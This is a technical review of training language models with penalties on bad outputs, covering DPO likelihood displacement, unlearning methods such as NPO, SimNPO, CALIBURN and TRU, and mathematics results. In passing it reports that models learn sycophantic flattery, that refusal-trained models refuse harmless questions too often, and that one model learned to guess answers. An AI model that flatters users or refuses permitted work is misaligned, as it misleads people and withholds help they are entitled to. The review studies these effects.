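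Penalising a response the model often writes spreads probability to the alternatives, while penalising one it rarely writes mainly reinforces its most likely response. If the labeler in the first example had penalised "blue", its probability would have dropped from 60% to 45%, "grey" would have risen from 25% to 36%, and "green" and "red" would have gained slightly. This difference is one reason DPO tends to work better on the model's own recent responses than on responses from another source.

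Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real models by training small Pythia and Qwen models with DPO on sets of 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of many responses, including the preferred and rejected ones and rephrased versions of both. All of these became less likely, which extends the pattern of likelihood displacement. To find where the probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good response, and the concentration of probability on them may explain why some models trained with DPO repeat themselves.

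The proof covers only the penalty, whereas DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland left the interaction between the two for later work, but they did test a remedy. They ran supervised fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the later penalty would fall on responses the model was likely to write. The resulting model was slightly worse than one trained in the usual way when the two were compared before DPO, but after DPO it won 65% to 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 52% to 60% with Claude.

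### Close substitutes in unlearning

In unlearning, the responses that gain probability may contain the same information as the one that loses it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that gradient ascent and NPO lowered the probability of the exact text in the forget set while raising the probability of other tokens that were already likely at the same positions. The models then produced high-confidence rephrasings that kept the sensitive content. For example, if the forget set contains "She lives at 12 Elm Street", the model might become more likely to write "Her home is 12 Elm Street". The paper's remedy is to penalise the model's own high-confidence outputs along with the original text.

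*ReLearn* (2025) describes a two-stage "probability seesaw effect". In Llama 2, several tokens were plausible at the position the paper examined. NPO made the second most likely token the most likely, and that token could be just as sensitive as the first. Gradient ascent went further, suppressing one likely token after another until the probability was spread over random tokens. In Gemma, a single token had held nearly all the probability, so there was no strong second choice and random tokens gained probability directly.

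### Penalising wrong answers in mathematics

Redistribution can also work well if the model already assigns enough probability to good answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics by penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones, a method they call negative sample reinforcement.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition-style problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and an automatic checker marked each one right or wrong. Training lowered the probability of the wrong solutions and ignored the rest. A second set of models trained only on the right solutions. The researchers compared both sets with models trained by PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), two reinforcement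 learning methods that use right and wrong solutions together. GRPO scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem.

The main measure was Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, on the MATH test problems and two mathematics competitions:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 |
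|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Wrong answers, plus right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

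With one attempt, the model trained only on wrong answers was within 1.5 points of PPO and GRPO on every test. It did better than both on all three tests with 256 attempts, although its AIME lead over GRPO was only one problem out of 30 (53.3% against 50.0%).

Rewarding right answers alone also improved accuracy on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. It had learned to repeat the solutions it had already found, and it produced other correct approaches less often.

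The untrained model already solved 96.9% of the MATH problems when given 256 attempts at each. Penalising wrong answers left that figure unchanged but raised the first-attempt score from 63.2% to 75.7%. So on MATH, the penalties mostly made the model more likely to write solutions it could already produce. Results for Qwen3-4B support this reading. In its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length, that model scores 94.5% on MATH at the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking switched off, and penalising wrong answers brought its score to 94.0%, close to GRPO's 93.9%. Rewarding right answers alone did not improve it.

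### Why the penalties worked

No human judged the solutions, but the labels did require correct answers, because the checker needs something to compare each solution with. The checker also makes penalising wrong answers much more informative than it sounds. Every solution is either right or wrong, so

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid x) = 1 - P(\text{right} \mid x).$$

Making wrong answers less likely therefore amounts to making right answers more likely. If the model could write unlimited solutions to each problem, a single update on the wrong ones would point in the same direction as a single update on the right ones. The results differed because the model wrote only eight solutions per problem. Rewarding a right solution takes probability from all other solutions, including right ones the model did not write, while penalising a wrong solution gives probability to the others and so keeps alternatives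 available.

In the mathematics experiment, if penalising one wrong answer moved probability to another, the model would eventually write that one and the checker would mark it wrong too. A fixed forget set doesn't guarantee this, because it lists only some bad responses, and probability may move to an unlisted one that is just as bad.

Zhu and colleagues give other reasons why their method is stable. As in gradient ascent, the change to a token's score contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Wrong solutions are full of ordinary words and grammar to which the model gives probabilities near one, and for a token with a probability of 99% the factor is only 0.01. The penalties also stop once the model solves a problem every time, because no wrong solutions remain. Since the model writes the solutions itself, the penalties usually fall on reasonably probable responses,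 where squeezing is weaker.

These protections have limits. Performance declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong answers for hundreds of steps. Their Weighted-REINFORCE method, which also trained on right answers at a tenth of the weight, avoided this decline and was among the best at nearly every number of attempts. They acknowledge that they tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning.

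### Results on other models and tasks

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models with a larger set of mathematics problems. Their baseline was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that trains on both right and wrong solutions.

Training on wrong answers alone helped only one of the three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, though less than when trained on both right and wrong answers, and with 32 attempts it did about as well as the DAPO model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, got worse. Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without further training, made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to others, until irrelevant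 tokens became common.

Training on right answers alone was not a reliable alternative. It also harmed the DeepSeek model, and Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working through the problem. In further tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training worked best when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones, compared with a tenth in Weighted-REINFORCE.

*EAPO* (2026) studied open-ended question answering, which lacks the definite right answers of mathematics. It likewise found that training on only good or only bad responses reduced performance. Giving bad responses five times the usual weight produced the highest reward, but the reward fluctuated heavily late in training.

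Wrong solutions can also be useful alongside right ones. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a fixed set of solutions from a stronger model, including the incorrect ones that developers normally discard. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions, then trained on both kinds. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.1% on a set of 500 MATH problems after training on 131,000 solutions, matching a DeepSeek model of the same size trained on 800,000.

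### Penalties on content that right answers share

A wrong solution usually contains much correct work. The equation may be right and the mistake may come on the last line, but the penalty applies to every token. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, argue that the penalty also suppresses steps that appear in correct solutions, and that weighting wrong answers more heavily makes the problem worse.

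The ResRL method reduces the penalty on tokens in wrong solutions that resemble tokens in correct ones. The network represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. For each problem, ResRL finds the main directions in which these representations vary across tokens from the correct solutions. It then measures how much of each token's representation in a wrong solution lies outside those directions. Suppose each representation has two numbers, and those from correct solutions vary only in the first. A token from a wrong solution at (3, 0) lies entirely within that direction and gets the smallest penalty, while one at (0, 3) lies entirely outside it and gets the full penalty.

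Lin and colleagues tested this on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the average accuracies over 16 attempts:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1% | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

ResRL's gain over Weighted-REINFORCE was 1.1 to 4.9 points. This supports the idea that indiscriminate penalties do some harm, although the largest model did better with Weighted-REINFORCE on two of the six sets, in one case by only 0.1 points. Lin and colleagues call Weighted-REINFORCE "negative sample reinforcement", but both it and ResRL also reward right answers at a tenth of the weight. ResRL also needs right answers to identify which parts of a wrong solution to spare.

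### Endpoint probing

The softmax calculation describes a single training step. Over thousands of steps, and alongside rewards for good responses, penalties might no longer steer the model in a consistent direction. In their study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues developed a test for this called endpoint probing.

They let training finish, gave the final model new prompts and saved its responses, which they call endpoints. They then went back to earlier saved versions of the model and asked whether the penalties at that stage were moving it towards those responses. The score is

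$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{-},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss on the endpoints and $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ is the part of the training loss that penalises bad responses. The dot multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. With two parameters and gradients of (2, 1) and (1, −1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A positive score means that a small step to reduce the penalty loss would also make the final responses more likely. Since gradients add, the same calculation can score the rewards for good responses separately. The scores closely tracked the actual effect of single steps in DPO and PPO.

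| Method | Models | Direction of the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion parameters | Towards the final responses throughout |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | Pythia-2.8B | No clear direction |
| DPO, prompts from a different dataset | Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B | Away at first, towards them later |
| PPO, prompts from a different dataset | Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B | Away throughout |
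| GRPO, using software tools | Gemma 4 E4B | Mostly away |

The NPO result is less informative than it looks, because penalties were the only thing changing that model and so should, on average, lead towards wherever it ended up. The useful finding is that they did so steadily at every stage. A positive score also doesn't mean that the final responses are good, since a model that ends up producing gibberish could score positively too.

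In DPO, the preferred responses contributed most to the model's movement towards its final behaviour on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, they contributed most early in training, and the penalties contributed most later. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help DPO to generalise to new tasks. Moving away from the final behaviour can also be useful, since win rates fell when they removed the penalties from the early part of training, where those penalties were having that effect.

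In PPO and GRPO, the rewards moved the model towards its final behaviour and the penalties opposed that movement. Wang and colleagues interpret this as exploration, with the penalties keeping the model trying alternatives instead of settling early. That fits the greater variety of solutions in the mathematics experiments, but the probing scores alone can't establish whether the alternatives were better. The scores do show that a single-step account of where probability goes doesn't predict what penalties do over a whole training run that also includes rewards.

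### The via negativa argument

Cheng offers a general explanation for the success of negative feedback, drawing on the idea of *via negativa*. The writer Nassim Taleb uses this old theological term for the idea that, under uncertainty, removing what is harmful is more reliable than adding what seems beneficial. Cheng also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it.

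The argument distinguishes preferences from prohibitions. Whether one response is better than another depends on many interacting qualities. The right amount of detail, for instance, depends on the reader's expertise and affects what counts as concise. Cheng concludes that no finite set of comparisons can describe what people prefer. On this view, prohibitions form a finite list, and a person can check whether each one applies to a response without considering the others. Each prohibition permanently rules out some responses, and after enough of them, almost any remaining response is acceptable.

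Cheng presents no new experiments, so the argument depends on how well it explains existing ones, including D2O, KTO and the mathematics results.

The claim that prohibitions are finite is plausible for written rules but not for training examples. The rule "Don't state falsehoods" covers an unlimited number of false statements, but a negative example contains only one. *RLCSD* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, observes that correct solutions tend to follow a few standard strategies, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. Its method judges a model's solutions partly by comparing them with a known wrong one. When the two contained very different errors, the resulting signal encouraged the model's wrong solution 51% of the time. Averaging over several known wrong solutions reduced this to under 8%. In mathematics, then, right answers may be easier to list than wrong ones.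 The checker used by Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem because it applied a single rule to every new solution.

Some prohibitions also depend on context. Giving out a person's address may be a serious breach of privacy in one conversation and part of filling in a delivery form in another.

In training, penalising one response can raise the probability of another that was penalised earlier. This contradicts Cheng's further claim that a new prohibition never reopens a region that an earlier one closed. The claim is true of a list of rules, because a response that breaks the first rule still breaks it after someone adds a second. But in the example about the sky, penalising "green" reduced its probability to 2.7%, and if a labeler then penalised "blue", another step of the same size would raise "green" to about 3.2%. The rephrased secrets in unlearning are a more serious case, since there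 the penalty itself made closely related bad responses more likely.

The last step, that whatever remains will be acceptable, depends on the model. Cheng recognises that the good responses have to come from pretraining. In tests by Tang and colleagues on three models, the same kind of penalties improved one, harmed another and led the third to produce garbled text.

Cheng also uses the argument to explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. People comparing two responses sometimes prefer the one that flatters them, so the model learns to flatter. Asking people what is wrong with a response might help by directing their attention to errors. But someone who misses the flattery when comparing responses may also miss it when looking for faults. Cheng cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI as a successful use of prohibitions. In this method, a model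 criticises its own responses using a list of written principles and then rewrites them, so it also has improved responses to learn from.

The theory predicts that more capable models will write shorter, denser responses, because they have learned more about what to leave out. Cheng supports this only with informal observations. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on mathematical problems, penalising wrong answers made solutions longer, and rewarding right answers made them shorter. Extra length in a mathematical solution may be useful working, so these results don't settle the question for ordinary conversation.

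Cheng concedes that prohibitions are not enough for helpfulness, creativity or tone, which leaves safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency for negative feedback. Of the three, factual accuracy may be the hardest to achieve this way. Penalising a false statement helps if the model already gives the true one a reasonable probability, as it often did in mathematics. If the model never learned the fact, the probability may well go to another false statement.

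## What negative-only training still needs

NPO needs no preferred response, but it still needs a reference model, and researchers usually add a retain set. The reference model takes up memory throughout training, and someone has to choose data that represents what the model should keep. Some later methods try to remove one or both requirements. Others go back to giving the model a good response to imitate.

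### Retain data

The developer chooses the weight of the retain loss relative to the NPO loss. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 while removing 10% of TOFU's invented authors. General ability rose with each increase in the weight. Surprisingly, forget quality also rose up to a weight of 2, then dropped at 5.

The retain loss can improve forget quality because TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, which answers questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with invented details. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. They think the drop at a retain weight of 5 may come from NPO's smaller share of the total weight, which is only a sixth at that setting. Their optimiser rescales updates to roughly the same size whatever the size of the loss, so a heavier retain loss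 leaves less of each step for forgetting.

Retain data is unusually easy to choose in TOFU because it is the rest of the same small dataset, in the same format. A developer who wants to remove a novel from a model trained on much of the internet has no such ready-made set. *MUSE* (2024) is closer to that situation. Its forget sets come from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and GPT-4 wrote questions about excerpts, with answers of a few words copied exactly from the text. The benchmark scores how closely a model reproduces the passages it should forget, how well it answers questions about them, and, as a measure of utility, how well it answers questions about texts it should remember. All three scores measure overlap with the original wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

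Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, ran several methods on MUSE:

| Model | News: copying forgotten text | News: forgotten facts | News: facts to keep | Books: facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
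| NPO with a retain loss | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO with a retain loss | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 48.3 |

Even with a retain loss, NPO reduced the model's score by about a third on the news facts it should have kept, and by almost two-thirds on the book facts. On news, NPO almost eliminated copying from the articles the model was meant to forget, but the model retained most of their facts.

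An overall score can hide such losses. When Fan and colleagues used NPO with a retain loss on TOFU's 5% forget set, model utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, but the overlap between the model's answers about retained authors and the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.47. The utility score also covers real authors and general facts, where results barely changed or rose slightly.

### SimNPO and the fault in the reference model

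Fan and colleagues attribute part of NPO's trouble to its reference model. NPO measures forgetting by how far a response's probability has fallen from its starting value, but starting values vary widely. Suppose the tokens of one ten-token answer, which the model memorised well, have an average probability of 0.95, and those of another average 0.3. If training halves every token's probability, both answers become about 1,000 times less likely, and NPO then gives them the same weight. But the model could still quite easily write the first answer, whose tokens now average 0.475, whereas it was never likely to write the second.

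Fan and colleagues describe a problem in NPO that they call reference model bias. After NPO training on TOFU's 5% forget set, forget quality was close to zero for the answers the model had memorised most strongly. It was also lower for the shorter half of the answers (0.58) than for the longer half (0.81). Each token in a response adds to the gradient, so long answers tend to produce larger updates.

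They also found a problem at the start of training, when NPO's weight is still close to 1 for every response, easy or hard. The first pass through the data is therefore close to gradient ascent, and it reduced general ability more than the first pass with their alternative, SimNPO.

SimNPO removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

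The constant γ is an optional margin, which Fan and colleagues normally set to zero. Writing $\bar p$ for the (geometric) average probability of the response's tokens, the loss is then

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}\bigr),$$

and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}.$$

The loss still has a lower limit of zero, but the weight now depends on the response's current likelihood rather than on how far that likelihood has fallen. In the example, with β = 1 and before the division by length, the strongly memorised answer starts with a weight of 0.97 and the other with 0.46. After the halving, the weights are 0.64 and 0.26. The strongly memorised answer, which is harder to forget, has more than twice the weight of the other at both points.

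Fan and colleagues tested the explanation on a small GPT-2 model trained on artificial number sequences. The sequences to retain moved among the numbers 1 to 3, and the two groups to forget moved among 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. When sequences in the second group were a quarter as long as those in the first, NPO had to damage performance on the retained sequences more than SimNPO did to forget the second group as thoroughly as a model retrained without it.

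The results on real text are mixed. On TOFU's 5% forget set, SimNPO raised forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99 and utility from 0.57 to 0.58. Both forget-quality values are far above the 0.05 threshold, so neither model differed significantly from the retrained one on this test. The gain on MUSE's book facts, from 23.7 to 48.3, is more convincing, but the gain on news was only about two points.

SimNPO also loses the fixed point that the reference model provided, which makes it easier to train too long. Yang and colleagues ran it without retain data on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Random guessing gives about 25% on both tests. After one pass through the computer security data, the model scored 34.2%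 on the hazardous questions and 54.3% on MMLU. After a second pass, it scored 25.5% and 28.8%, close to guessing on both tests. On biology, however, the second pass was necessary to bring the hazardous score close to guessing. That score fell from 54.1% to 27.1%, while MMLU fell from 56.1% to 47.4%.

### CALIBURN's token-by-token loss

CALIBURN, the method that Yang and colleagues first circulated as CATNIP, tries to do without both the reference model and the retain data. It treats every token as a separate example. For a token with probability $p$, it replaces the reference probability with $1 - p$, the model's current probability of writing anything else:

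$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CALIBURN}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \log\Bigl[1 + \Bigl(\frac{p_i}{1-\hat p_i}\Bigr)^{\beta}\,\Bigr]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The hat on $\hat p_i$ marks a copy that training holds constant when computing the gradient.

With β = 1, the loss for one token equals $-\log(1-p)$, which is the unlikelihood penalty from 2019. The updates differ, though, because CALIBURN holds the denominator fixed. This table gives the strength of the push on the token's own score:

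| Token probability | Gradient ascent, $1-p$ | Unlikelihood, $p$ | CALIBURN with β = 1, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

CALIBURN pushes weakly on tokens the model has already stopped producing, which prevents the runaway updates of gradient ascent. The push also starts out weak on tokens that are almost certain, many of which are ordinary grammar. Yang and colleagues used β values from 1 to 6. Higher values strengthen the push on likely tokens and make it fall off more sharply below a probability of 0.5.

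Yang and colleagues looked at individual tokens, which they chose and sorted by hand, after unlearning Harry Potter. CALIBURN had lowered the probability of "Snape" by 90% and NPO by less than 1%, while "in" hardly changed under either method. But NPO lowered the probability of "Voldemort" slightly more than CALIBURN did, and CALIBURN lowered that of "us" by 16% while NPO left it unchanged.

These are their WMDP results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, in percent. Lower is better for the hazardous questions and higher is better for MMLU:

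| Method | Retain data | Biology | MMLU after biology | Computer security | MMLU after security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 63.7 | 58.1 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| NPO | No | 62.7 | 56.9 | 36.9 | 55.3 |
| NPO | Yes | 63.2 | 57.7 | 39.6 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | No | 27.1 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 54.3 |
| RMU | No | 25.8 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 25.5 |
| RMU | Yes | 31.9 | 57.2 | 26.9 | 57.8 |
| CALIBURN | No | 28.4 | 51.4 | 28.7 | 53.0 |

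Among the methods that used only the forget set, CALIBURN best balanced forgetting with general ability. RMU with retain data produced roughly as much forgetting and preserved about five more points of general ability. Without that data, RMU reduced the model to guessing, so its good results elsewhere depend heavily on the retain set.

NPO removed almost none of the model's biology knowledge in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Liao and colleagues had tested it on the same model and benchmark and found that it destroyed most of the model's general ability. Differences in settings could explain the conflict, since Yang and colleagues trained only selected layers. A single NPO result is therefore weak evidence about the method in general.

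For Harry Potter, Yang and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and added 400 questions to MUSE's original 100. Here the retain data was a penalty on changes in the model's predictions for other text:

| Method | Retain data | Harry Potter knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| NPO | No | 25.2 | 54.8 |
| NPO | Yes | 33.6 | 59.5 |
| SimNPO | No | 6.9 | 51.8 |
| CALIBURN | No | 2.3 | 52.2 |
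| CALIBURN | Yes | 0.0 | 59.5 |

Retain data weakened forgetting with NPO but slightly improved it with CALIBURN. It also cut CALIBURN's drop in MMLU score from about eight points to one. CALIBURN can run without retain data, but these results are a good reason to use some if available.

The training text also mattered. When Yang and colleagues replaced the books with 132 short questions and answers, CALIBURN reduced Harry Potter knowledge to 0.7 while keeping MMLU at 59.1. The knowledge score was 21.2 with a fixed reference model in place of $1-p$, and 35.0 when the loss treated each response as a whole instead of token by token, so the token-level treatment contributed more than $1-p$ did. However, the training pairs and most of the test questions came from the same earlier project and may resemble each other closely.

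NPO did badly on these short pairs whatever the value of β. In runs on a sample of the questions, a β of 1 left the score on Harry Potter knowledge unchanged. A β of 0.05 cut that score from 40.6 to 10.6, but it also cut the score on knowledge the model should have kept from 82.4 to 46.2.

CALIBURN did less well on TOFU, where Yang and colleagues added a retain loss to every method because general ability was too low to be meaningful without one. On the small model Phi-1.5, CALIBURN passed the forget-quality test for the 1% forget set but failed it for the 5% and 10% sets.

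In Fan and colleagues' MUSE tests, a different model retrained without the Harry Potter books still scored 28.9 on questions about them, so a knowledge score of zero isn't quite what unlearning aims for. A score of zero means that the answers share no words with the correct ones, whether the model is giving wrong answers, refusing or writing gibberish.

### Positive targets that models write

A negative example doesn't specify what the model should say instead of the forgotten answer. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* that the model may then disclose part of that answer, refuse inconsistently, or produce corrupted or unrelated text. Several methods therefore add back a positive target, written by a language model rather than by people.

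**Alternative answers.** *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) introduces AltPO, which gives the model a question and the answer it should forget, and instructs it to write a plausible answer with different facts. If the true answer is that an author writes in English, the alternative might be that the author writes in Spanish. AltPO then applies the DPO loss, with the alternative as the preferred response and the true answer as the rejected one, and adds a retain loss.

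Training on only one alternative answer to a question would teach the model to state a new false fact with confidence. AltPO therefore samples several alternatives for each question, so that none dominates. The two answers in each pair are very similar, and DPO can make both less likely when that happens. This matters less here than in ordinary alignment, because another plausible made-up answer would work just as well as the ones in the training data.

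Mekala and colleagues also noticed that TOFU's forget-quality test never looks at what the model writes. It only compares the probabilities of prepared sentences. They had GPT-4o mini judge whether answers about forgotten authors made sense and fitted the question. These are the results for Llama 2 on the 10% forget set:

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
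|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO easily passed the standard test but scored only 0.20 for sensible answers, so it succeeded less fully on TOFU than one would conclude from the p-values. The gap between NPO and AltPO was smaller on the 1% forget set, where they scored 0.65 and 0.83. Nonsensical answers can also be a privacy problem, since someone who sees a model give them about a particular person can guess that its developer removed that person's data.

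**Preferred probabilities.** *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to write preferred answers by working on next-token probabilities. At each position in an answer to be forgotten, the method, DiPO, makes two altered versions of the model's own token scores, without input from a person or a second model. Lowering the scores of the tokens that the model is most confident about gives a preferred distribution, $\pi_w$, and raising them gives a rejected one, $\pi_l$.

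DiPO puts these two distributions into a Bradley–Terry comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiPO}} = -\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[D(\pi_l\|\pi_\theta) - D(\pi_w\|\pi_\theta)\bigr] - \beta\bigl[D(\pi_l\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - D(\pi_w\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Each $D$ is a KL divergence summed over the positions in the answer. The first bracket grows as the model moves towards the preferred distribution and away from the rejected one. The second bracket stays constant during training and makes the whole expression zero at the start.

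Suppose the model gives "English" a probability of 0.8 and "Korean" and "Chinese" 0.1 each. The preferred distribution might be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the rejected one 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Apart from constants, the first bracket is then

$$-0.5\log\pi_\theta(\text{English}) + 0.25\log\pi_\theta(\text{Korean}) + 0.25\log\pi_\theta(\text{Chinese}).$$

The first term is gradient ascent at half strength. The other two terms raise the probability of particular alternatives, which NPO doesn't do. If the model reaches the preferred distribution, the loss with β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.34.

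Qin and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.86 for DiPO on TOFU's 10% set, compared with 0.45 for the best of the other methods they tested, which included NPO and AltPO. Mekala and colleagues had measured 0.68 for NPO and 0.74 for AltPO, so the size of DiPO's advantage depends on which baseline scores are used. The benefit is clearer in the sample answers. When asked to name a retained author from Santiago, the DiPO model gave the right name, while the NPO and AltPO models invented one.

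DiPO does not check whether its alternatives leave out the information to be forgotten. In one example, the model was supposed to forget that an author usually writes in English. The DiPO model's output was that her newest books are in Chinese, "unlike her earlier works written in English". Qin and colleagues count this as successful forgetting, but the output still contains part of the true answer.

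Targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), from Liao and colleagues, trains the model to recognise a forbidden topic and decline. They write one instruction for each unlearning task, describing what the model should refuse. For each question in the forget set, a DeepSeek reasoning model then explains why the question falls within the topic and writes a polite refusal that offers a harmless alternative. The loss combines supervised fine-tuning on these targets with gradient ascent and a retain loss.

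Liao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on WMDP's biology questions. Each score below is the average of three grades from 0 to 10, awarded by a DeepSeek model:

| Training | Unlearning quality | Quality of answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 4.21 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 1.09 |
| TRU | 7.01 | 4.19 |
| TRU without the reasoning | 8.99 | 2.87 |
| TRU without gradient ascent and the retain loss | 5.50 | 2.92 |
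| TRU without the written targets | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second column is a fairer comparison for NPO because the unlearning grade rewards clear refusals. In that column, TRU's score stayed close to the original model's, while NPO's fell by about three-quarters. But TRU's average obscures some loss in quality. Its answers to other questions became more readable but less specific and less logical than the original model's.

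Refusals without reasoning scored highest on unlearning but damaged the model's other answers, because it learned to refuse too often. The reasoning appears to help the model judge which questions to refuse. The instruction must also be precise. When Liao and colleagues widened the forbidden topic from the author profiles in TOFU to personal information in general, the model wrongly refused questions that only hinted at such information.

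### When a negative example is enough

A negative example can be enough to stop a model from reproducing a particular text. NPO cut the copying of news articles on MUSE from 58.3 to 2.5, well below the retrained model's 20.8. A positive target would add little, since an article the model should no longer recite has no obvious right continuation. But the NPO model could still answer most questions about the articles, so the same training would not satisfy a request to remove the facts.

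A positive target is worth adding when people are likely to ask about the forgotten material and read the reply. At a tenth of a cent per response, writing five alternative answers as targets for each of the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% forget set would cost only $2. With these targets, AltPO raised the score for sensible answers from 0.20 to 0.86.

The choice of target depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. Invented facts suit TOFU's fictional authors and hide that anything has been removed. A refusal is safer for real people's details. For hazardous knowledge, the refusal can also include an explanation, so that users with legitimate questions know why they aren't getting an answer.

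Positive targets don't replace retain data. AltPO, TRU and the method from Ju and colleagues all include a retain loss, because a target for forbidden questions doesn't directly train the model's answers to other questions. A developer with no suitable retain data could use CALIBURN instead, but it lowered MMLU scores by five to eight points in Yang and colleagues' main tests.
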